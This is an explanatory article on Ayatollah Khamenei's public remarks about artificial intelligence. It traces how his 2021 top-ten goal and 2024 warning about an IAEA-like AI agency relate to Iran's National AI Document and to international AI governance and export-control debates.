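# Ayatollah Khamenei's public statements on artificial intelligence, sovereignty and global AI governance

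## The 2021 call for Iran to join the top ten countries in AI

Ali Khamenei (1939–2026) held Iran's highest office, Supreme Leader, from June 1989 until an airstrike killed him on 28 February 2026. He usually spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) in a few sentences within longer speeches, but two of those remarks strongly influenced Iranian policy. In November 2021 he asked that Iran be at least among the world's ten leading countries in AI. In August 2024 he warned that other powers might create an international agency whose permission Iran would need to use the technology. His son Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded him on 8 March 2026, has since also spoken about AI.

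### How a remark becomes an instruction

The Supreme Leader commands the armed forces, ranks above the elected president and holds office for life. Under Article 110 of the constitution, as translated by his office, he sets the state's "general policies" after consulting the Expediency Council, an advisory body, and supervises how others carry them out. *The Nature of the "General Policies of the System"* traces both powers to the 1989 constitutional amendments, made the year Khamenei took office, and examines the policies' legal force.

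A sentence in a speech is not a general policy in this sense, but when the Leader names a goal in public, officials have good reason to treat it as an order, even if he phrases it as a wish. The president has to act in line with the Leader's directives, and ministers work under the president. *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a study by the American cybersecurity company Recorded Future, likewise calls the 2021 remark a "directive" and describes the policy work after it as a top-down effort.

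The most important body in this chain for AI is the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which sets state policy on culture, education and science. In December 1984 it replaced a body charged with bringing the universities into line with the 1979 revolution. The president chairs it, but Khamenei appointed most of its members. Its decisions have the force of law, and only the Supreme Leader can overrule them. In 2024 the council approved Iran's AI strategy, the National AI Document, which adopts Khamenei's top-ten goal.

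### Science as a source of power

Khamenei had argued for years that a country's power comes from its science. A University of Tehran journal printed extracts from one of his addresses to scientists as its opening article, *گزیده ای از بيانات مقام معظم رهبری در دیدار جمعی از نخبگان* ("A selection of the Supreme Leader's remarks at a meeting with a group of elites"). He told the scientists that science gave the West its wealth and power and lets it bully others today. He therefore warned them about plots against the Islamic Republic, many of which he said target scholars, students and universities, and asked them not to let these plots succeed.

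In November 2015, Khamenei told academics that science was a nation's most important tool for dignity, progress and power. He acknowledged that the modern university had come to Iran from the West, but argued that Iranian schools had been training great minds for a thousand years, such as Ibn Sina, the medieval philosopher and physician. Two years later, he told students that "advancements in science will make the country more powerful" and, in the same speech, named the United States as Iran's top enemy, according to The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace.

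Khamenei linked research and enmity just as directly in a January 2019 speech to the staff of a state body for cognitive science. *Review of the Islamic Republic of Iran's strategies for developing artificial intelligence* (Faiz Afra, 2025) opens a collection of his AI-related statements with that meeting. Khamenei warned the researchers that the front lines between Iran and its enemies had not moved and would not move, and that forgetting this could be like a dangerous valley in the path of their work.

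Few people would dispute Khamenei's claim that science adds to a country's power. His claim that hostile states set out to keep others from it is more contentious, though he had some evidence. The United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran and re-imposed sanctions, and a 2022 United Nations report cited by Recorded Future found that investors' interest in Iranian technology start-ups fell substantially after 2018. But Recorded Future also blames state control at home for stifling private innovation, a cause that Khamenei's account of foreign plots hardly allows for.

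Khamenei gave perhaps the plainest version of the doctrine eleven months after the AI speech, on 19 October 2022 according to MEMRI (2022), an American organisation that translates Middle Eastern media. In the summary by Iran's Foreign Ministry, *Meeting of the Supreme Leader of the Islamic Revolution*, he argued that powerful states use weapons, deception and even science to dominate others, so a university that raises the country's scientific level is in effect a defence against them. He then defended the nuclear programme, saying that if Iran had not started when it did, it would have had to begin ten years later and would have achieved nothing for thirty years after that. The summary does not mention AI, but the reasoning is easy to apply to it. If catching up takes decades, a country should enter a new field before it can see what the field will be good for.

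### The speech of 17 November 2021

Khamenei made the AI request at his annual autumn meeting with young scientists and prize-winning students, which the Tehran daily Farhikhtegan (2019) described as a chance for them to put complaints and proposals to him directly. At the 2019 meeting, he had already said that Iran was among the leaders in some new disciplines, but that this was "not enough" because science elsewhere was moving fast and Iran had old backwardness to make up. The quotation is from *Although We Could, We Never Approached Nukes Because They're Haram* (2019), a page on Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iranian weapons programmes.

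In 2021 six of the guests spoke, including the AI researcher Razan Chahardoli, according to the English report that the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution (2021) published the next day. Their points included the use of AI to protect children online and the harm that digital change can do in a country that has not built up its own capacity. Khamenei thanked the speakers for what they had told him, so a speaker had probably mentioned AI before he did, and his remark may have been partly a reply.

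His main theme was "soft war", meaning an attack on a nation's confidence in itself. According to Press TV's *Iran's Leader* (2021), a same-day report by Iran's state English-language broadcaster, he said colonial powers try to make a nation "ignorant and indifferent toward its talents", or get it to deny that it has any. As a historical example, he cited the memoirs of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, on how the British had worked to destroy Indians' sense that they could rely on themselves. He argued that the purpose was theft, saying that "Ignorance is a prelude to plunder." He also cited a Qur'anic warning that the enemy wants believers to neglect their weapons, and connected it with the foreign pressure over Iran's drones and missiles.

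Khamenei wanted Iran first to close the gap with the leading scientific countries, then to make discoveries of its own, and eventually to build a new Islamic civilisation on useful science. He imagined a time when people everywhere would have to learn Persian to read the latest scientific findings. He wanted researchers to work on water shortages, traffic, emptying villages, taxation and the banks, and he praised countries where the state gives a university a problem and pays if the university solves it. He did not object to young scientists going abroad if they meant to come back, but he called it a betrayal of the country to talk them into leaving.

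He also discussed knowledge-based firms, an official Iranian category for companies that build their business on research. The vice president for science had reported that these firms produced less than one per cent of gross domestic product. Khamenei asked for at least five per cent within three to four years. To get there, he said, car makers and other large industries should use the firms' products, the government should keep out competing imports, and state broadcasters should help advertise Iranian goods abroad. In return, he told the firms not to use their protected market to raise prices or let quality slip.

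### The wording of the goal

The council's long report has three sentences on AI, between passages on university funding and emigration. The published versions differ slightly. Faiz Afra quotes the Persian sentence that contains the goal, and the translation in the first row is literal.

| Version | What AI is | The goal |
|---|---|---|
| Persian, in Faiz Afra | (goal only) | "reach at least the first ten countries of the world" |
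| Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution | "essential and future-making" | "among the top 10 countries" |
| Press TV | important and "future-making" | "among the world's top 10 leading countries" |
| Recorded Future | "an important and futuristic issue" | become a top ten country |

Two of these differences matter. All three English versions drop the Persian phrase "at least", so tenth place sounds like the goal rather than the minimum acceptable result. "Futuristic" is also weaker than "future-making", because it doesn't convey that the technology will shape the future. "Future-making" fits the rest of the passage much better, since in all three English versions Khamenei's reason for caring about AI was its role in how people will run the world.

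That reason is about government, and the argument for a high rank seems to depend on the older doctrine that science brings power. If that doctrine is right, and AI will be one of the means by which the powerful govern, then a country far down the list will live under arrangements made by others. Khamenei did not spell this out. Neither Iranian report records him accusing anyone of trying to keep AI from Iran, an accusation he would make in 2024. He also did not explain why he chose ten.

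In the reports that the council and Press TV published, Khamenei does not say which AI ranking he meant, nor does he give a deadline, a budget or the name of a ministry that should do the work. Both reports are summaries, so they may have left out details. For knowledge-based firms, however, they show that he gave a starting figure, a target and a period of years in the same speech, so anybody could later check whether Iran had met the target.

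In July 2020, sixteen months before the speech, the newspaper Farhikhtegan ran a report headlined *ایران صدرنشین غرب آسیا و نهم دنیا در هوش مصنوعی* (2020), which ranks Iran first in West Asia and ninth in the world in AI. By whatever measure the newspaper used, Iran had met the goal before Khamenei set it. Other measures placed it far lower. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that scores governments on their readiness for AI, ranked Iran 91st of 193 countries in 2024. A country can publish many papers and still own few advanced chips, so an official who had to show progress could choose the most favorable ranking.

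The gaps also left room for interpretation. Faiz Afra, a vice president for culture at Islamic Azad University, divided Khamenei's statements into short units, labelled each one and derived national strategies from the labels. The top-ten sentence became evidence for "the need to pay attention to AI development". The strategies also cite the same speech as the authority for careful planning and suitable management structures, though neither is in the AI passage as the council and Press TV reported it. Something similar probably happened in government offices, where a one-sentence wish could be used to justify almost any programme that promised to raise Iran's position.

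### What Iran had before the speech

By November 2021, Iran already had institutions and policy research relevant to AI. It had a vice presidency for science, created in 2006, whose tasks included developing technologies of national importance, and a state research institute for information and communications technology that dated back to 1970. The cognitive science body whose researchers Khamenei met in 2019 worked in a related field. Faiz Afra cites work by Pourezzat and colleagues, from the Persian year that ended in March 2021, on which uses of AI national policy should prioritise.

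According to Recorded Future, the AI roadmap, the new committees and the national strategy all came after the speech. The earliest dated body devoted to AI in its account is a commission that the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution set up in September 2022. Some organised work may be older than the speech, because the research institute also has an AI centre for which Recorded Future gives no founding date.

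Khamenei's remark may have prompted the policy work that followed, but the order of events does not prove it. Germany had published a national AI strategy in 2018 and the United States in 2019, and Iran's government, which often compared itself with other countries, would probably have wanted one before long. His influence on the target is clearer. Later planners adopted the goal of a top-ten ranking, but had to decide for themselves what the ranking should measure and when Iran should reach it.

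## From speech to national strategy, 2022 to July 2024

A national AI roadmap put the first figures on the top-ten goal. According to Recorded Future, its planners compared the strategy documents of 23 countries and planned for Iran to reach the goal by 2032. They wanted AI to contribute 12 per cent of gross domestic product and attract $8 billion in investment, and 80 per cent of research to meet the country's own needs. Iran would also have to train 600,000 AI experts by the Persian year that starts in March 2031. Under these targets, the roadmap listed 14 broad policies, 47 narrower ones and 155 projects and activities.

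The state's own budget was far too small to cover the $8 billion. Recorded Future found conflicting figures for Iran's AI funding around 2024, from $50 million to about $100 million. At $100 million a year, spending $8 billion would take eighty years. Iran, which was under sanctions, would have needed private and foreign investors to supply most of the money.

In September 2022, the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution set up an AI commission. Its members came from every branch of the armed forces, the intelligence and higher education ministries, and Khamenei's office. His staff could therefore press his views in meetings without him speaking publicly.

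Khamenei seems to have said little about AI in public during this period. The Foreign Ministry's summary of his October 2022 speech on science does not mention AI, and the speeches Faiz Afra relies on date from January 2019, November 2021 and August 2024. Faiz Afra also quotes several undated sentences, including a call for self-sufficiency in AI, so Khamenei may have made other remarks. But officials who wanted to cite him on AI in these years probably had little more than the three sentences from 2021.

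### Competing drafts

Iran had a roadmap and a commission by the end of 2022, but nobody had settled who was in charge. A July 2023 study in Iran's *Journal of Science & Technology Policy*, quoted by Recorded Future, found "still no relative consensus among actors for dividing tasks and missions."

On 7 November 2023, nearly two years after Khamenei's speech, the council decided that Iran should have a final National AI Document. President Ebrahim Raisi issued the decision on 29 December, according to Good News Agency's *Iran national AI org inaugurated in Tehran*. The decision assigned the drafting to the science and technology headquarters in the council's secretariat, which was to work with ministries, universities and research institutes. Raisi had already ordered the creation of a national steering committee and a National AI Center on 3 December. In a headline that month, Farhikhtegan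 expressed hope that such a centre could stop state bodies from working in isolation from one another.

They were still doing so the following June. In Iran Daily's *Iran targets top five global AI ranking* (2024), Mohammad Reza Hasani Ahangar, a member of the steering council and president of the Revolutionary Guards' Imam Hussein University, said the communications ministry and the National Center for Cyberspace had one document, the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution had another, and the AI centre was working on a third. He thought the country had plenty of strategies but lacked a division of labour. Farhikhtegan counted 18 government bodies with a part in AI, plus eight other state institutions, including the judiciary and parliament.

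### Session 901 and the smaller council

Raisi's death in a helicopter crash in May 2024 delayed the council's next meeting by about a month. Mohammad Mokhber, the acting president, chaired it. The National AI Document dates this meeting, session 901, to 18 June, but Farhikhtegan and EghtesadOnline's *Iran approves general articles of AI Document* (2024) both date it to 19 June.

The official text lists two approvals because two bodies approved it in stages. The heading cites session 901 of the full council, and the paragraph below cites session 483 of a smaller body, the *shora-ye moein* or "assisting council". At session 901 the full council approved only the general articles, as EghtesadOnline reported at the time. It also passed a one-article decision to create a national steering council and the National AI Organization. Under that decision, it delegated the remaining work to the smaller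 council, which then approved the full text.

The wording of Iran's AI strategy was not yet final when news outlets announced in June that the country had approved it. On 2 July, Farhikhtegan described most of the contents but still reported that the council had approved the outline. According to Recorded Future, the council's review covered the Organization's statutes and 18,000 supporting documents, and was partly meant to ensure that the project was not "tainted by Western influence."

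The council formally issued the Document on 20 July 2024. It went to the cabinet, the General Staff of the armed forces, the defence and intelligence ministries and the body that manages the Shia seminaries, among others. Filterwatch (2025), which monitors internet policy in Iran, ranks it as the top layer of four kinds of state directive on AI, but says these often compete with one another.

### What the Document takes from Khamenei

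The preamble's one passage on Khamenei and AI says that, at his meeting with elites, he stressed AI as an important capacity for systematic governance and wanted its development to suit Iran's own conditions and needs. It gives no date, but the description fits the November 2021 meeting, where he also linked AI with government.

The passage does not mention the number ten. The top-ten target appears later, in the vision statement, as the state's own aim, with no citation and without the "at least" of the Persian speech. The Document therefore credits Khamenei with the subject and its link to government, but not with the target. Anyone who knows the speech can infer that the target came from it.

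His influence extends beyond that one passage, however. The drafters twice appeal to the "Second Phase of the Revolution", his 2019 statement for the Islamic Republic's fortieth anniversary. They also put "self-belief" first in a list of what Iran needs to join the leading countries, ahead of skilled people, private business and technology transfer. National self-confidence was also the main theme of the 2021 speech.

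Article 2 sets out eleven principles. The fourth combines self-reliance and self-belief with growth from within and an outward-looking approach. The sixth is to preserve national "independence, security, interests and authority" as AI develops around the world. The ninth is to deal intelligently with the great powers in order to break up monopolies.

The ninth principle is the closest to what Khamenei would say about AI a few weeks later, though it names no country, gives no method and does not mention an international agency. It was already official policy 38 days before he warned about such an agency on 27 August 2024, so the drafters cannot have taken it from that speech. They may have drawn on his older argument that powerful states use science to dominate others, or his office may have contributed through the commission. The idea may also have been common among Iranian officials, and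 Khamenei may have taken it up from them.

The tenth principle is to prevent the misuse of AI "for the domination of people by people", and also the domination of people by AI. Rejecting domination is standard language in Iran, where the constitution bases foreign policy on it, but concern about domination by AI is less expected in a text about national power. Article 5, as Farhikhtegan summarises it, calls for research on how AI affects human thought, feeling, morals and spiritual life, and for schools to strengthen what people do better than machines so that people avoid an unequal contest with them.

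Some of the planned uses fit poorly with a principle against domination. Farhikhtegan lists twenty priorities, including a system to monitor whether public figures observe Islamic ethics and another to measure public opinion automatically. Many of the others are ordinary, such as virtual teachers, assistants for doctors, better crop planning and speech recognition for Persian dialects.

### A place among ten by 1412

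Khamenei gave no deadline for the top-ten goal, but the vision sets one of the Iranian year 1412 (March 2033 to March 2034). Filterwatch dates the goal to 2032, but that is the roadmap's year. The Document describes its horizon as ten years, and 1412 is ten years after 1402, when the council ordered the final draft.

Because the field changes quickly, the drafters set target values for five years only. Eighteen days before promulgation, Farhikhtegan printed the names of the indicators without their values. This is a selection:

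| Area | What the planners would measure |
|---|---|
| Human capital | University places in AI; share of workers with short AI training |
| Infrastructure | Computing power for AI; shared data storage and processing |
| Science and research | World rank by h-index, a measure of how often others cite a country's papers; AI journals in the top two quartiles |
| Innovation | Approved AI products; international patents |
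| Economic competitiveness | Large AI companies; sales and staff of knowledge-based AI firms |
| International interaction | Foreign investment; joint projects; Iranian AI platforms with over 200 million users |
| Effectiveness | Rank in the Government AI Readiness Index |

None of these measures is an overall ranking of countries in AI, so officials could still pick the one that suited them. But the last row constrains that choice because it refers to the Oxford Insights ranking, in which Iran stood 94th in 2023. By including it, the planners accepted a foreign measure on which Iran was more than eighty places short of the goal.

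The platform indicator is also ambitious. Iran has about 90 million people, so most of a platform's 200 million users would have to be abroad. It is unclear where they would come from. On international cooperation, the Document aims to give priority to "aligned" countries, in the interests of Iran and the Islamic world, but does not say which countries are aligned. Recorded Future expects Iran to turn to China and Russia. That is a reasonable guess, but both have large AI companies and little obvious need for an Iranian platform.

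### The National AI Organization

Article 7 of the Document concerns the National AI Organization, which is meant to carry out the Document's plans. Under the rules that Farhikhtegan published, the vice president for science proposes its head and the president appoints that person for four years. The head must report every year on how far Iran has met the indicators. Saeed Reza Ameli, a University of Tehran professor who led the commission that finalised the Document, expected the head to rank as a vice president and sit in the cabinet.

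The Organization first operated as the National AI Center because a new organisation under the presidency has to go through several legal steps. TV BRICS's *Iran opens national artificial intelligence organisation* reports that the vice president for science, Dehghani Firouzabadi, attended the launch in Tehran. Recorded Future cites a Tasnim News report on the opening dated 10 July 2024, so the Organization opened ten days before the council promulgated the strategy it was supposed to implement.

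Ameli told Farhikhtegan that the guarantee of the Document's execution was "the president himself". This was an odd guarantee in early July 2024, because one president had died and the next had not yet taken office. The new government soon had different ideas about the Organization. Ameli also admitted that Iran had not invested heavily in AI.

Mohammad Hadi Bokaei, who ran the AI centre at the state's information and communications technology research institute, had a more basic objection. He estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 25,000 A100 chips and thought Iran might have fewer than 200. He argued that if the state gathered its money and equipment in one organisation, that organisation would attract severe sanctions as soon as it matured, and many specialists would then avoid working with it. He wanted the organisation to fund companies and universities rather than run projects itself.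 His argument is a problem for the top-ten plan, because the central body meant to end the duplication would also give foreign governments a single target.

### How officials used his name

Hasani Ahangar gave Khamenei the most credit. In the Iran Daily interview of 23 June 2024, he attributed Iran's AI capacities to Khamenei's "continuous demand" in AI and cognitive science over the previous 12 years. He said that Khamenei's strategies had led the state to aim for the top ten, and that Khamenei considered the work so far commendable but insufficient and wanted "speed of action". He gave no dates or speeches for these claims. The newspaper put "top five" in its headline, although the interview mentions only the top ten.

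Behrouz Minaei, secretary of the state headquarters for AI technologies, gave a different account on 1 June in Hamshahri (2024), the newspaper of Tehran's city government. He called AI a strategic matter on which the country's prestige depended. He said Raisi had understood this and that, apart from the Leader's emphasis on the subject, Raisi's attention to AI came from the depth of his own knowledge. Minaei was speaking less than two weeks after Raisi's death and probably meant this as a tribute, so it is weak evidence of Raisi's motives. Still, it shows that a senior AI official could publicly distinguish the president's interest in AI from the Leader's wishes.

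### How much began with the speech

Recorded Future's analysts write that Khamenei's ambition "initiated a flurry of government-led activity", but some evidence from Iranian officials makes "initiated" hard to defend. The order of events does fit the claim, and Hasani Ahangar's account supports a link between Khamenei and the target.

Bokaei's institute had worked on AI for more than a decade by 2024 and opened its AI centre in the Persian year 1399, which ended eight months before the speech. Even Hasani Ahangar, who gives Khamenei a great deal of credit, dates Khamenei's demands to about 2012. Ameli explained the Document to Farhikhtegan without mentioning Khamenei. He presented it as the latest in the council's series of national documents, after those on nanotechnology, biotechnology, aerospace and cognitive science, and noted that other countries were creating national AI bodies and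 that the United Arab Emirates even had a ministry.

The Document took 32 months to go from the speech to promulgation, which is also slow for a flurry of activity. In the middle of that period, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave governments a new reason to write AI policy. By March 2024, the *Journal of Science & Technology Policy* had published a special issue on generative AI, in which 43 experts disagreed about whether Iran should restrict ChatGPT.

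The speech explains the scale of Iran's AI ambitions better than it explains the activity itself. Alongside the top-ten place, the Document also aims to make Iran the AI research hub of Southwest Asia. Without Khamenei's sentence, the planners might well have settled for that regional target.

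## The August 2024 warning about an international AI agency

Khamenei returned to AI on 27 August 2024, at his first meeting with President Masoud Pezeshkian's new cabinet. Foreign reporters mostly covered his statement that there was "no barrier" to dealing with the enemy in some places, which ABC News' *Iran's supreme leader opens door to negotiations with United States* treated as a sign that nuclear talks could resume. But he set a limit, saying "For our plans, we should not wait for approval by the enemies," and his remarks on AI also dealt with approval.

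In his office's French account of the meeting, leader.ir's *Première rencontre aprés la formation du nouveau gouvernement* (2024), Khamenei gives the ministers thirteen pieces of advice. The eighth, on governing cyberspace, includes his remarks on AI. MEMRI's *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei* (2024) has the fullest English translation of the passage. Khamenei said that AI was progressing at an astonishing speed and that Iran's military and civilian bodies already used it. He warned them not to be misled by this, because "being end-users is not an advantage." He said Iran had to master the technology's deep layers, which others controlled. If it failed, they might create a body like the IAEA for AI, and Iran would then have to ask permission for some uses and be refused permission for others.

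He did not explain what the deep layers were. They presumably include chips, data centres and the ability to train models, but not finished applications.

Just before this passage, Khamenei had repeated his 2022 point about the harm of starting late, again with nuclear energy as his example. On cyberspace, he wanted the government to write laws where none existed, and he pointed to France, which had recently arrested a man for breaking its rules. He probably meant Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, whom French police had detained three days earlier. Khamenei therefore objected to foreign control of Iran's technology, but not to a state controlling technology on its own territory.

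According to Recorded Future, Khamenei also called the work begun under Raisi a "good initiative" that "unfortunately remains unfinished", and wanted the new National AI Organization to continue it under the president's direct supervision. Recorded Future places this advice both at this meeting and at the ceremony where he endorsed Pezeshkian, but the web page it cites takes its title from the August speech. The advice was more specific than his 2021 remarks, which named a goal but no institution.

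### Which words are his

Faiz Afra quotes the central sentence in Persian, with a gap in the middle. Translated literally, Khamenei said that if you cannot secure the deep and varied layers of this technology, tomorrow they will make "a station like the atomic agency" for AI, and if you reach that station, you must get permission. Iranians usually shorten the IAEA's name to "atomic agency", so MEMRI's "IAEA-like body" conveys his meaning. But MEMRI's translation omits the word "station" (*istgah*), which ordinarily means a bus stop or railway station and here suggests a checkpoint that latecomers have to pass. It also says that others "might" create the agency, while the Persian says they will.

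Iran Daily's *Leader green lights 'engagement', nixes trust in enemy* has a harsher version of the warning, in which "the world's opportunists and those seeking power" try to set up an agency to prevent other countries' progress. The same sentence appears in Iran News' *Leader Urges Iran's Breakthrough in AI Technologies*, which credits the Tasnim news agency, so Iran Daily probably did not invent it. The French account from Khamenei's office also quotes him directly as mentioning "opportunists" and world powers.

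MEMRI, however, worked from a video clip, and its translation of the AI passage marks no gap and doesn't use the word "opportunists". It calls the agency's founders "they". Someone may have cut the clip, but it seems more likely that Khamenei's office added the description when it summarised the speech. The comparison with the atomic agency and the need for permission can safely be attributed to Khamenei. "Opportunists" is at least what his office wanted people to read. The stated motive, to hold other countries back, comes from the news reports, although it fits what he had been saying about science for years.

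### The argument

Put in order, the agency warning makes four claims:

1. Other countries control the deep layers of AI, while Iran only uses the results.
2. They are preparing an international agency for AI, modelled on the IAEA.
3. The agency will permit some uses of AI and refuse others.
4. A country that masters the deep layers in time will not have to ask.

Khamenei only implied the last claim, which can be read two ways. His literal wording presents the agency as a result of Iran's failure. IDSA's *Iran Digest* (2024), a monthly bulletin from an Indian defence institute, follows this reading, in which the countries that dominate AI could turn it into "another exclusive domain" if Iran falls behind. This is somewhat plausible, because a few countries can close a field to others more easily than many can. The other reading is that the agency is coming anyway and Iran has to be ready before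 it opens. Both readings imply that Iran should hurry.

Khamenei's claim about control was broadly right. Bokaei's estimate of Iran's chips, made the same summer, shows how far Iran was behind the leaders. But control is split among several "others". The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Even the United States has not mastered every layer in his sense. It is secure because its suppliers are allies who also depend on it.

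China is a more useful comparison for Iran. The United States restricts the chips China can buy, and the Netherlands does not let ASML sell it the most advanced chipmaking machines. Chinese companies have still built the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A country can evidently build strong models without controlling the whole supply chain, but China has an electronics industry and a domestic market that Iran can't match.

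### What the IAEA does

The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully and checks that they are not diverting material to weapons. It does not license countries to use nuclear energy. Its inspectors count nuclear material and install cameras, and its director reports to a board of 35 states. If the board finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

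Most of those commitments come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Iran joined as a state without nuclear weapons, which obliges it to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The article does not mention uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Iran says the right includes enrichment, and the United States has disputed that.

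One clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports Khamenei's suspicion better than anything in his speech. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so, and they kept their weapons while other members promised never to build any. Countries that already had nuclear weapons wrote this exemption for themselves.

Iran's own nuclear dispute began in 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz without having told the IAEA. Khamenei's warning does not mention this concealment. The IAEA's board sent the case to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council demanded a halt and then imposed sanctions. According to The Iran Primer, Khamenei later endorsed the 2015 agreement, under which Iran limited its programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States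 left the agreement in 2018. That June, Khamenei said Iran would not accept "being under sanctions while limited in the nuclear field". ABC News reported that by the time he warned about AI, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons, and had barred some of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

In this history, the IAEA supplied findings, but governments imposed the restrictions: the Security Council adopted the UN sanctions, supplier countries declined to sell equipment, and the US Treasury punished those who traded with Iran. Khamenei's description of an agency that grants permission therefore doesn't fit the IAEA very well.

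He would probably have found the distinction empty. In a June 2025 speech on enrichment, reported by Israel Hayom (2025), he described independence as relying on one's own capabilities rather than the approval of outside powers. The Iranian Embassy in Copenhagen (2025) also quotes him asking, "From what legal standpoint do you presume such a right?" The legal basis was that Iran had signed the treaty and was bound by the Security Council's resolutions, but this does not address his political complaint that the countries enforcing the rules had exempted themselves from many of them.

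### Who was preparing an agency

The idea of an IAEA for AI predates Khamenei's warning. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. They wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above some threshold of capability or computing power. Less advanced systems would be exempt. The next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create one.

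An academic proposal came closer to what Khamenei feared. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed an organisation that would certify whole countries for their oversight of AI. Its members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to export specialised chips to them. A country in Iran's position would have to meet the standards or go without the hardware. But the organisation would judge how a country regulates AI, whereas Khamenei described an agency that would rule on each use.

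Governments did not take up any of these plans. The UN's advisory body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024, 23 days after Khamenei spoke. The body considered an agency with powers to verify and enforce, but decided against recommending one for the time being. It wrote that states might need such an agency if the risks grew more serious. It instead proposed a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments, and a fund to help poorer countries access computing power and data.

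The General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's scientists assess evidence, but their reports may not prescribe policy. The dialogue is a meeting, and the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications* describes plans for a government and an outside organisation to co-chair each thematic session, with panel members or other experts introducing the subject. Neither body has the power to inspect data centres or deny anyone an AI model.

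The United States, the country Khamenei distrusted most, has also been among the strongest opponents of an agency. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released earlier that year, opens with a statement by Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance."

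Khamenei's claim that "they are currently preparing for this" was therefore half right. Influential people had proposed an agency, and a UN body was considering the idea when he spoke. But the proposals came from a company, a UN official and academics, and the strongest AI power did not want an agency. A government that expects to stay ahead in AI has little reason to share control with an agency in which its rivals would have a vote.

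### Permission by licence

The United States was already doing part of what Khamenei expected from an agency, through export controls. Since October 2022, exporters have needed permission from the US Commerce Department, in the form of a licence, to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Iran had no legal route to these chips because of an American trade embargo imposed decades earlier.

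In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have extended this system to most of the world. Close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits on how many they could buy, and a third group, which included Iran, China and Russia, would have remained shut out. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, which are the numbers needed to run them. It came closer to what Khamenei had warned about than anything the UN has discussed, but one government wrote it alone. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

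The AI Action Plan continued the effort to control chips after that rule. It recommends exploring features that would let officials verify where advanced chips are, to keep them out of countries of concern. Such a system would allow a kind of remote inspection, although smugglers would have an obvious reason to defeat it.

In 2026 the United States also began to restrict finished models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but stated that this was not a licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing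 System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that the result was licensing in practice.

The episode supports Khamenei's concern about needing permission, but it undermines his argument that mastering the technology removes that need. Anthropic had trained its own models and mastered the deep layers as well as any company, yet it still had to wait for its government. If mastery frees anyone from needing permission, it frees the state with authority over the developer. Khamenei might have readily accepted this, since he wanted Iran's AI organisation directly under the president.

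American officials now also use the nuclear comparison. According to Bursa's *Digital nuclear weapons*, CIA director John Ratcliffe likened the most advanced models to nuclear weapons and warned that adversaries were trying to steal America's lead. Officials who think of AI this way are likely to want control over who gets it, whether or not they want an international agency.

Proposals to slow AI down could still lead to an international AI agency. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block risky training. Later that month, Altman and Brockman, two of the three people behind OpenAI's 2023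 proposal, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

These plans would restrict the leaders first, and a country as far behind as Iran might even gain time to catch up. The difficulty would be enforcement, because an international limit on training is of little use if developers can move to a country that ignores it. Supporters of the limit would eventually want to know how much computing power Iran had, and something like the agency Khamenei warned about might then become necessary.

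### Would mastering AI free Iran from asking?

Open-weight models seriously weaken the claim that foreigners could forbid particular uses of AI. Once a company has published a model's weights, no agency can recall the copies, and Iranian engineers can adapt them to Persian or to military use without permission. A defender of Khamenei could reply that a downloaded model still leaves Iran as an end-user, which is true. Iran would have no control over whether a better version followed, and it would need chips to run the model for millions of people. Still, Iran would be much safer with a permanent copy than with an account that a supplier can close.

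Iran's nuclear record is a stronger objection to the argument. Iran mastered enrichment, but it faced heavier sanctions as its programme advanced, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That October, Khamenei said the United States had no standing to decide which countries should have nuclear capabilities, according to Iran International. He was right that bombing a plant does not erase what engineers know. But Iran had built up its nuclear capability partly so that other countries could not dictate to it, and Israel and the United States attacked it over that capability.

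The best reply is that mastering enrichment gave Iran something to bargain with. Western governments had spent years demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, but in 2015 they accepted a limited programme. They probably would not have conceded as much to a country that had only blueprints. However, this capability also put Iran in danger, because it was enough to alarm Iran's enemies but not enough to deter them. If rival governments come to see advanced AI as a weapon, a country close to leading in AI could face a similar danger.

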